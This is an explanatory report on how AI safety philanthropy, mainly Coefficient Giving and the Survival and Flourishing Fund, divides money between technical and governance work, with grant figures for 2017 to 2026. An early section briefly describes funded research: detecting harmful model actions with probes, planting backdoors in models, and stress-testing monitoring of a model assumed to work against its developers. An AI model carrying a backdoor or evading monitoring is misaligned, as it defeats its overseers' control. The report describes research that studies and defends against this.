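# How AI safety money and people are divided between technical and governance work

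## What counts as technical work and what as governance?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially the very large harms that could follow if people misuse highly capable systems or lose control of them. People in the field usually divide it into technical and governance work. Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave safely, or to detect when they do not. Governance work deals with the laws, policies, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and includes advocating for them.

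Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. By 2022, a few hundred people worked in the field full time. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). How much of this growth went to technical work and how much to governance depends partly on how one defines them, because much of the work could count as either.

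### The clear cases

Some projects are plainly technical. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, open in early 2025, covered 21 research areas. In one, researchers build "probes" that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to try to detect when the model takes a subtly harmful action. In another, they plant a backdoor in a model that has had safety training, then test whether standard methods can find or remove it. In a third, called control, they assume that a model might be working against its developers and stress-test the monitoring and restrictions around it to learn whether it could get past them.

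Day-to-day governance work is quite different from technical work. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, could propose to draft a government policy in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out, or to work out who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. Other people in governance take jobs inside government, where political and relationship-building skills matter as much as knowledge of the subject, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Governance also includes advocacy for legislation and work on the rules that AI companies set for themselves.

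In these cases the division is easy. Technical researchers study or change AI systems, and governance workers try to inform or change what people and institutions decide about those systems. Work is harder to classify when someone studies or changes an AI system in order to influence those decisions.

### Work that fits neither category cleanly

Technical AI governance is the clearest example of work that is technical in the skills it requires but governance in its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". One of the open problems it lists is how to verify the location of AI chips. Rules about where advanced chips may go are hard to enforce without a way to do this, and building one is a job for hardware engineers and cryptographers.

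Reuel and colleagues classify research by its purpose. They treat technical AI governance as a subset of AI governance, and they exclude work that directly improves the safety of AI systems unless it also supports governance. The rule is coherent, but applying it requires knowing why someone is doing the research. For example, their catalog includes machine unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning is also one of the 21 areas in the technical safety call, where the purpose is to remove dangerous knowledge such as how to exploit software flaws. Two teams could therefore run nearly the same experiment and have one counted as governance and the other as technical safety.

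Job titles are not a reliable way to separate technical from governance work either. A "Technical Governance Researcher" job listed on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* combined technical analysis with policy design and the study of standards and governance proposals. Someone in that job could reasonably be counted as half technical and half governance.

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, raise the same problem on a larger scale. A typical evaluation measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. A safety researcher might use the result to judge whether a safeguard works. A company might use it to decide whether to release the model under an if-then commitment, which requires the company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Coefficient Giving has solicited evaluation work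 through three calls. Its technical safety call included control evaluations, its governance call listed model evaluations under technical AI governance, and a separate call covered improving capability evaluations.

Information security here mostly means stopping thieves or hostile states from stealing a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Coefficient Giving listed cybersecurity for model weights under technical AI governance. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a strategy essay by its leaders Berger and Oehlsen, instead groups information security with interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and other technical methods. Both classifications seem reasonable, since the work uses engineering tools to control who holds a powerful system.

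Forecasting means predicting how fast AI will advance and with what effects. Epoch AI, a prominent research group in this area, tracks the trajectory of AI through benchmarks and data, and its results inform both technical research plans and government policy. Field-building means the training, fellowships, events and career support that bring people into the field, and it can serve either side. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. An earlier grant helped the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. EA Funds, a grantmaker for smaller projects, puts forecasting and field-building in neither category. It names technical safety and governance as the main focus of its new Transformative AI Fund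 and calls the other two "supporting fields".

Berger and Oehlsen divide Coefficient Giving's AI strategy into visibility (knowing what AI systems can do), safeguards (preventing the worst outcomes) and capacity (people and institutions able to respond), rather than into technical and governance work. Safeguards alone includes interpretability research, company safety policies and proposals such as California's SB 53, which sets safety requirements for large AI developers. Anyone who wants to work out the technical and governance shares of Coefficient Giving's grants therefore has to re-sort them.

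### Money, people and organizations

The split between technical and governance work can differ depending on whether one counts money, people or organizations, mainly because technical research can use a lot of money without employing anyone. The technical safety call offered grants purely for research expenses, such as access to companies' AI models or rented computing power. Such grants raise technical spending without adding to the headcount, and the governance call had no equivalent category.

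A policy group presumably spends most of its budget on salaries, since its main input is the time of researchers and advocates. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, offered $134,500 to $170,000 for a research fellow in the United States in a 2026 listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the total depends on the group's hiring success and computing needs. At the middle of the fellow's pay range, $52 million would cover about 340 fellows for a year, before benefits and office costs, which is on the order of the whole field's headcount in 2022.

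Computing is only part of the difference. Resolution also plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, so each dollar of its salary budget buys less staff time. Theory once required little spending beyond salaries, but the group also intends to pay for AI models to do part of the reasoning. Some governance work is expensive per person too, above all election campaigns, which can spend millions of dollars on advertising with very few staff.

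Counting organizations gives yet another result, because it ignores their size. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a $68 million grant, but it still counts as one organization. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute also count as one each, although Resolution received sixteen times as much money. Many new governance groups could therefore appear while governance's share of the money falls.

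### Who pays

A few private funders supply most of the philanthropic money. One is Coefficient Giving, financed mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving accounted for well over half of the philanthropic money through 2024. It also advises dozens of other donors, according to its managing director, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. Governments fund their own AI safety institutes and some outside research. AI companies employ safety and policy staff and give some grants, and investors back for-profit safety companies such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Political donors are a newer source. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety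 PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes political action committees that favor AI safety as "a major funding force" in the 2026 US midterm elections.

Grants cover only part of the field. In a comment under lukeprog's post, Marcus Abramovitch pointed out that many full-time safety workers have jobs at AI companies or in government and don't need grants. The funding sources are also less independent of one another than they appear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz, Tallinn and the employees of AI companies hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a fall in AI share prices would hit several supposedly separate funders at once.

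### How a grant works

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a proposal and senior colleagues decide whether to back it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the company that employs most of the staff generally recommends the grant to a legally separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which makes its own checks and sends the money. Almost every grant that gets conditional approval is paid. In 2024, the median time from formal approval to payment ranged from 22 days for US nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad.

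A commitment is the money a funder promises in a grant, often for several years. Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, or about $23 million a year, but a yearly total of commitments includes the full sum in the year it was promised. Resolution's grant is $160 million with conditional money included and $108 million without it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* uses "formally committed" differently, to mean funds that the recipient has already spent or contracted to spend.

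General support is money that an organization may use as it chooses. A restricted grant pays for a particular project, and the recipient must return any money unspent by the end date or ask for an extension. The distinction matters when dividing funding into technical and governance work because, when a group that does both receives general support, its managers decide how much goes to each, often after the funder has announced the grant.

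Regranting means passing money from one funder through another to the final recipient. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a £15 million research fund of the same name, backed by governments, companies and philanthropies. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the fund awards money to independent researchers. Adding OpenAI's giving to the fund's awards would count those dollars twice.

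## How has the largest funder divided its grants?

Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its AI governance team gave over $140 million that year, according to its job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). The split is nearly even, and this is probably the most reliable comparison for any single year, since both figures come from the funder and each covers roughly one team.

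It is harder to say how the split looked before 2025 or where it is heading. Coefficient Giving has released figures for single teams, groups of teams and whole divisions, and many of these figures cover different things. Outsiders have added up grants from its public database, which is incomplete. Anyone who wants a yearly series has to piece one together from these numbers.

### The first large grants

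When the field was small, one grant could make up most of a year's total. In March 2017, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in general support. Its technical safety giving rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, according to a dataset of AI safety grants and events that one person compiled in 2026 from public records. Without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 figure would have been about $13 million.

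In 2019 Open Philanthropy made the equivalent grant for governance work, committing $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

Both grants are somewhat hard to classify. OpenAI could spend general support on anything, including making its models more capable. CSET works on security and technology in general, which is broader than AI safety, but Open Philanthropy counted it as governance. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes Open Philanthropy's CSET grants as a way to get governments better advice on issues such as technology competition between great powers. Its list of governance grants is broad, including everything Open Philanthropy had funded at least partly in the hope of affecting AI governance.

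### From 2018 to 2023

The 2026 dataset also includes governance money, which rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were $1.5 million, $3.6 million and $10.3 million. Technical work received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received about 43% of the two combined. Taken at face value, these figures mean that governance money grew 46-fold in five years and had nearly caught up with technical money.

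The series probably covers only Open Philanthropy, although the compiler did not label it by funder. Its governance and technical figures for 2023 add up to $43 million, which is close to the dataset's total of about $46 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving that year.

The series also seems to leave out the $55 million grant to CSET in 2019, since the compiler's account of the series skips that year. If the grant were included, governance funding would have peaked in 2019 at three times its 2023 level, and the period would not show steady growth. The grant is larger than the total governance funding for the five listed years, which is $34 million.

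One way to correct for this is to spread the CSET grant evenly over its five years, at $11 million a year:

| Year | Governance series | With the 2019 CSET grant spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 2019 | not given | at least $11 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $14.6 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | $21.3 million |
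| 2023 | $18.4 million | $29.4 million |

With this correction, governance money grows by a factor of 2.4 between 2020 and 2023, instead of 12. In 2023 it is also larger than technical money, at 54% of the two combined. The correction is rough, because it spreads out one multi-year grant and leaves the others in the year Open Philanthropy made them. It may also be too small, because Open Philanthropy wrote of its "grants to CSET" in the plural, and any later grants would raise the governance figures further.

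The dataset's technical figures probably overstate the fall in funding between 2021 and 2023. They show $81.7 million for 2021, the highest of any year up to 2024, and $24.6 million for 2023. But the 2021 figure comes from a series of annual totals for each donor, and the compiler generally used the broadest total available for each year, so the $81.7 million may include governance and field-building. The comparable figure for 2023 is probably the $46 million for all of AI safety, which would still mean a large fall, but a much smaller one.

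Adding up individual grants would not solve the problem, because the dataset's list of them is incomplete. The Open Philanthropy grants on the list total $177 million, while the annual totals through 2024 add up to $305 million, so at least two fifths of the money in the annual totals is missing from the list.

The split before 2024 is therefore fairly uncertain. Governance's share in 2023 was probably between 40% and 55%, depending mainly on how one counts CSET. Governance funding appears to have started from almost nothing in 2018 and grown sharply after ChatGPT only if one leaves out the largest governance grant of the period.

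### Technical grants in 2024

For 2024 there are four competing figures for technical grants, ranging from $28 million to $50 million.

The lowest figure is from October 2024, when someone outside Open Philanthropy searched its grants database and counted $28 million in technical grants for the year so far, 68% of it for evaluations. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the true figure was higher, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website.

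The funder's own figures are higher but inconsistent. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed "roughly $50 million" to technical research projects in 2024. A November 2025 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, put the technical team's grants at $40 million. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave a figure of $46 million.

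It isn't clear why these three figures differ. Rounding may explain some of the difference. Berger may also have included research projects that other teams funded, whereas the advertisement was about the technical team's own grants.

Coefficient Giving's technical giving grew 3.4-fold in a year, from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, by its own figures. The $46 million is the best baseline because Coefficient Giving published it together with the 2025 figure and presumably counted both years in the same way. Baselines of $50 million and $40 million would give similar growth, 3.1-fold and 3.9-fold. The October count would give 5.6-fold, but that would compare an incomplete list for part of a year with a full year's giving.

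The share spent on evaluations also matters, because evaluations can serve either technical or governance work. In the October count, it was 68% of $28 million, or about $19 million. Berger wrote that the technical team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard tests of systems that carry out multi-step tasks. That is 50% to 63% of the year's technical money, depending on which of the funder's totals is used. So evaluations did take at least half of the technical money, as the October count found, though 68% was probably a little high.

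Some of these benchmarks had governance uses from the start. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using them to help measure whether AI systems could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. All other technical research that year, including interpretability and alignment, received only $15 million to $25 million. Berger thought technical spending in 2024 had been too slow.

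### Technical grants in 2025

The figures for 2025 agree much better, and the final figure of $157 million is consistent with all of them. Early in the year, Open Philanthropy planned to give at least $40 million through its technical safety call. By November, Coefficient Giving expected the technical team to give more than $130 million that year. A second advertisement that month, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, put the team's annual grantmaking at about $150 million. *Coefficient Giving*, a fellowship listing by MATS, a training program for safety researchers, gives the 2025 total as "$150M+".

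Coefficient Giving spread that money over more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. Growth in 2025 therefore came largely from funding many projects, rather than from one or two huge grants as in 2017.

### The wider totals

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". It expects to commit over $1 billion to the same portfolio in 2026. These totals are much larger than the $46 million and $157 million for technical research because they also cover security and field-building. The portfolio's description leaves open whether they include governance too.

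The wording of the September post suggests that it mostly leaves out governance and policy work, which its phrase doesn't mention. Coefficient Giving's full description of its AI work lists governance and policy alongside technical research, capacity building (its name for field-building) and special projects for the case where transformative AI arrives within a few years.

However, the totals probably include some of the governance team's grants. AI information security is part of that team's job, and "security" is one of the three areas the totals cover. The September post also gives Epoch AI as an example of a fast-growing grantee, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended its grant.

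A rough check is possible using the figures for the whole division. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving expected to give over $500 million that year across all its work on catastrophic risks, which also includes biosecurity and forecasting. Biosecurity came to $65 million, so about $435 million was left for everything else. There are two extreme cases:

- If the $351 million included all of the governance team's grants, then about $84 million must have gone to the few remaining programs, such as forecasting and field-building that has nothing to do with AI. That seems like a lot.
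- If it included none of them, then the $351 million, the governance team's $140 million and the $65 million for biosecurity add up to $556 million. This fits "over $500 million" without any unexplained money.

So the totals probably leave out a good part of the governance team's grants. This is far from certain, because the $500 million figure was a forecast, and both that figure and the $140 million are minimums.

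The $194 million left after subtracting the $157 million for technical research from the $351 million is not all governance funding. If the $351 million includes all of the governance team's grants, about $54 million of the remainder is for something else. If it includes none of them, none of the $194 million came from that team.

The field-building in these totals is also hard to divide between technical and governance work. For example, Longterm Wiki, a site that republishes grant records, lists on its *FAR.AI* page a 2025 grant of $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach to build and coordinate "the fields of AI safety research and governance". Open Philanthropy filed the grant under capacity building.

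Technical research grew from 27% of the portfolio in 2024 to 45% in 2025, assuming that all of it falls within the portfolio. It accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase in the total. The rest of the portfolio, which includes security and field-building, grew much more slowly, from $122 million to $194 million. The shift toward technical research holds regardless of what the rest of the money paid for, provided that Coefficient Giving defined the portfolio the same way in both years.

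### What the governance team gave

The most direct evidence on governance is the team's own total of over $140 million for 2025. With $157 million for technical research, governance's share of the two combined is at least 47%.

That share includes work that many people would call technical. Coefficient Giving says the team funds policy research and advocacy in the US and abroad, strategic research and field-building, as well as evaluations and ways to verify that countries or companies are keeping to an agreement. It lists RAND's Meselson Center, which wrote a report on securing model weights, and three benchmarks (Cybench, CVEbench and BountyBench) as examples of past grants for AI information security. Benchmarks therefore appear in the descriptions of both teams' work.

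Reclassifying $10 million from governance to technical raises the technical share by about three percentage points, so reclassifying $30 million would raise it from 53% to 63%. Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown of the team's $140 million that would show how much to reclassify.

In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's governance team had 11 people, and the funder called it "our largest AI team". The funder said its technical team had tripled in a year to six people, only three of whom were grantmakers. The two teams had similar budgets, so the technical team handled about twice as much money per person. The difference in staff therefore doesn't reflect how the funder divided its money.

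There seems to be no public total for the governance team in 2024, which is the biggest gap in the series. The dataset's $18.4 million for 2023 can't fill it. An increase from that figure to over $140 million would be more than sevenfold in two years, but the dataset's figure appears to exclude CSET and comes from public records, while the team's total includes evaluations, security and field-building. Some of the growth is surely real, but it is impossible to tell how much from these two numbers.

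### Adding up the public grants

In principle one could avoid these problems by adding up the individual governance grants. In practice the sum comes out far too low.

Two of the clearest cases are from 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists a two-year general support grant of $11,510,081 to that think tank, which works on AI policy, standards and international governance. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists two grants totaling $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Together these come to $14.5 million, about a tenth of what the governance team gave in 2025. Adding the dataset's $18.4 million for 2023 brings the total to about $33 million. Both organizations also received grants in 2024, which would raise the total somewhat, and counting Epoch AI's $68 million in 2026 as governance would triple it. The public grants identified here for 2023 to 2025 still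 fall well short of what the team gave in 2025 alone.

There are at least three reasons why a sum like this misses money:

- Open Philanthropy filed similar grants under different headings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's grant is under Navigating Transformative AI, the name of the funder's AI program. GovAI's grants are under Global Catastrophic Risks, although the description says that they belong to the AI focus area. Anyone who adds up only the AI program will miss them.
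- The database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, as Berger explained. These donors provided about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. In 2025 they provided over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving.
- Some grants are not public at all. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, relies on public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and its author notes that the total of the nonpublic ones is unknown.

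Counts from the database will understate governance's share if policy grants are more likely to be private or to come from other donors. That seems plausible because some policy work is politically sensitive, but the public figures don't show whether it is true. They do show that the database is a poor basis for estimating the split after 2023, so the team totals are better despite their fuzzy boundaries.

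### The series in one table

The table below puts the main figures together. Amounts in different rows often overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.3 million | Governance grants, apparently without CSET | 2026 dataset |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | Governance grants, apparently without CSET | 2026 dataset |
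| 2023 | $24.6 million | Technical grants | 2026 dataset |
| 2024 | $28 million | Technical grants on the public database by October | Outside count |
| 2024 | $40 million | Grants by the technical team | Coefficient Giving, November 2025 |
| 2024 | $46 million | All technical AI safety giving | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| 2024 | About $50 million | Commitments to technical research projects | Berger, March 2025 |
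| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building; governance unclear | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| 2025 | $157 million | All technical AI safety giving | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| 2025 | Over $140 million | Grants by the governance team, including evaluations and security | Coefficient Giving, 2026 |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building; governance unclear | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
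| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Technical safety, security and field-building; governance unclear | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |

Figures for both technical and governance grants are available only for 2023 and 2025. Governance's share was 43% in 2023, or 54% with the CSET correction, and at least 47% in 2025. Because the methods differ so much, the share could have risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same. Technical funding clearly grew very fast in 2025, but governance funding may have grown about as fast since 2023.

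### The large grants of 2026

The scale of giving changed again in 2026, faster than Coefficient Giving had predicted. In March it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, since some teams would focus on starting new organizations that could use more money later. In the spring it expected to give around $1 billion across "AI safety and catastrophic biorisk", according to one of its hiring posts. In August it committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, as much as in all of 2025. By September it expected to give over $1 billion to the AI portfolio alone, and had also given more than $150 million for biosecurity.

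Very large grants explain part of this. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made date from 2026. The biggest AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving has announced this year are these:

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Several years, partly conditional | Alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Control and other technical research |
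| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Tracking AI progress, benchmarks and economics |

Redwood Research is a technical lab that helped develop AI control. According to the 2026 dataset, it received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Its new grant is worth more than $35 million a year, over three times the largest of those yearly totals. Epoch AI's grant is more than double what the funder gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly funding has risen from at most $8.5 million to about $23 million.

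The policy grants with public amounts are much smaller. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11.5 million, and Resolution and Redwood together received about 20 times as much. The institute's grant comes to less than $6 million a year, about a sixth of Redwood's yearly amount. CSET's founding grant of $55 million is closer in size, but Open Philanthropy made it seven years ago and spread it over five years.

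These examples suggest that the 2026 money leans toward technical work, but the evidence is limited. Resolution, Redwood and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute add up to about $240 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. The examples also come from a post about a portfolio that may exclude most policy grants, so large technical grants are to be expected. There could be large policy grants in 2026 that the funder has not announced. Epoch AI's $68 million could reasonably be counted as either technical or governance funding.

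Multi-year commitments also make spending appear to rise faster than it does. The Redwood and Epoch AI grants add at least $138 million to the 2026 total but will pay for only about $58 million of work a year. The largest known multi-year grants are currently technical, so commitments probably overstate technical research's share of what grantees spend in 2026.

Governance totals will also become harder to compare over time. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy. Watney is taking over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team is now called AI Governance & International Policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser's team may still make some US policy grants during the handover, but its total for 2026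 could fall even if the funder's total governance spending rises. To compare 2026 with the $140 million for 2025, one would have to add the AI policy grants from Watney's team but leave out the Abundance & Growth Fund, which Watney also oversees and which mostly pays for work outside AI safety.

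## How do other private funders divide theirs?

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about three times as much to governance as to technical research. It is the only one of the larger private funders, leaving aside Coefficient Giving, that publishes enough to work out a split. Several of the others seem to lean toward governance too, judging by their programs and a few named grants. Schmidt Sciences is an exception, since it mainly funds academic research. The OpenAI Foundation may soon be the largest of the group, but it has not said who receives its AI safety grants.

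### How much they give

The figures below come from the November 2026 edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin*, which has the fullest list of totals. Many are its compiler's best guesses. The last column is a rough reading of each funder's programs and known grants.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Unknown |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Possibly governance |
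| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Probably governance |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Governance |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Governance in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Unknown |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Technical |
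| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Field-building |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10 million | Unknown |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Unknown |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Both |

These funders gave about $157 million in 2025, the same amount Coefficient Giving gave to technical research alone. For 2026 the total is about $850 million.

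The real increase is probably smaller than that. Most of the 2026 figures are targets, and Longview has taken down the hiring materials that mentioned $200 million. The 2025 total is too low because it omits Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some money also appears in two rows. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators.

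### The large funders with few public grants

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of the grants. The program covers AI model safety, defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. Only the first is clearly AI safety as most of the field uses the term, and the Foundation hasn't said how much each area will get.

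The OpenAI Foundation has published one large set of AI grants. *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 US nonprofits that will share $50 million. They provide community services, arts programs and local journalism, and are exploring how AI could help with that work. This is neither technical safety nor governance work, so the grants don't belong in either total.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. Longview reported directing over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025, while the bulletin gives $60 million in its table and over $75 million in its profile of Longview. The lowest figure may be the earliest. Longview's own total also includes work on nuclear weapons, so its AI giving was smaller than whichever figure is right.

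Longview emphasizes governance when it describes its AI grants. Its examples include US policy advocacy and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips to help verify or enforce rules about their use. Another example is digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, which is neither technical safety nor governance work. These are examples of what Longview was proud of, so they are weak evidence of where most of the money went. Longview sends the reports on its private funds directly to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects.

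The one part of Longview's giving with a public description of the whole portfolio is small. Its Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants in 2025, from $1.5 million that 2,171 donors contributed. They fall into two groups:

- On the policy side, recipients worked to shape the governance of advanced AI in the US and Europe. This included training people for government jobs and arranging discussions between the US and China about AI and arms control.
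- On the research side, recipients evaluated what AI systems can do, studied whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology, and looked at how rapid AI progress might affect society.

None of the research in this description is about making AI systems behave safely. The portfolio has a fair amount of technical work if evaluations count as technical, but little or none if only alignment, interpretability and similar work do. The fund is also a poor guide to Longview's other giving, because it accounts for only about 2% of the $75 million and Longview uses its private funds for riskier projects. Longview is now closing the fund.

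Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. AI governance is its only named AI program, but it is also interested in AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, which can involve technical research. It also funds work on animal welfare and democracy, so some of the $100 million may go outside AI safety.

Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on international cooperation and on building up AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia. The grantees it names include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. In 2026, it had mobilized more than $60 million by August.

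Astralis and Macroscopic are also running a joint call for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI development safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Suggested roles for these countries include using their place in the chip supply chain as leverage and acting as neutral parties that check whether others are keeping an agreement. Some of this work would need engineers, but the purpose of all of it is governance.

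The Future of Life Institute is missing from the bulletin's table, although it may be one of the richest organizations in the field. It received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025. Most of the recent projects that the institute highlights are policy or communications work, such as a declaration on "pro-human" AI and an index that grades AI companies on safety. But it has also funded fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who study existential risks from AI. The institute may do governance work itself and give much of its grant money to technical researchers, but one can't tell without yearly grant totals by type.

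### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the best candidate for a proper classification of grants into technical and governance work, and 2025 is the best year to use. The fund recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants that year, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The public list covers nearly all of its $35 million total.

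That isn't true of 2024. The year's total was $41 million, but the two rounds with totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to only $24 million. The rest may have gone through a committee that SFF set up that year to make grants without applications. Classifying only those two rounds would leave out about two fifths of the money. One of the two was a $4.1 million round for hardware-enabled guarantees, another way to enforce rules through chips, which is technical AI governance.

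Nearly all of the 2025 grants are for general support, so the list doesn't say what kind of work each one pays for. The table below therefore sorts them by what each recipient mainly did at the time:

| Category | Grants | Amount | Share | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 30 | $14.47 million | 42% | AI Policy Institute, MIRI, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
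| Evaluations, forecasting and other mixed work | 10 | $5.37 million | 16% | AI Futures Project, Palisade Research, Metaculus |
| Technical safety | 17 | $4.58 million | 13% | FAR AI, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program |
| Field-building, including journalism | 12 | $4.38 million | 13% | Lightcone Infrastructure, PIBBSS, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |
| Outside AI safety | 10 | $3.68 million | 11% | SecureDNA, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio |
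| Unclear | 9 | $1.86 million | 5% | Medronho, Missing Measures, Topos Institute |

Governance received 76% of the money that clearly went to either governance or technical work. The average governance grant was about $480,000, compared with $270,000 for technical research. Many technical grants went to individuals or very small teams doing theoretical work, such as John Wentworth, James Payor and David Lorell, who don't need large budgets.

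The largest recipient that is hard to classify is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.6 million. It did technical research for most of its history, but by 2025 it worked mainly on policy and public communication, arguing for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The table therefore lists it under governance.

The ten mixed grants are also open to argument:

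- METR and Palisade Research run evaluations.
- The AI Futures Project, Metaculus and Sage Future work on forecasting or on showing people where AI is heading.
- The Center for AI Safety does research, field-building and public advocacy. (Its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is in the governance row.)
- The Center on Long-Term Risk, ALTER, Forethought Research and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative combine different kinds of research or study broad questions of strategy.

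Field-building is less of a problem, but two of the recipients, MATS and PIBBSS, mostly bring people into technical research. The next table shows how much these choices matter:

| How to count the doubtful grants | Governance's share of governance and technical money |
|---|---|
| As in the table above | 76% |
| MATS and PIBBSS as technical | 71% |
| MIRI as technical | 68% |
| MIRI and all ten mixed grants as technical | 53% |
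| All ten mixed grants as governance | 81% |

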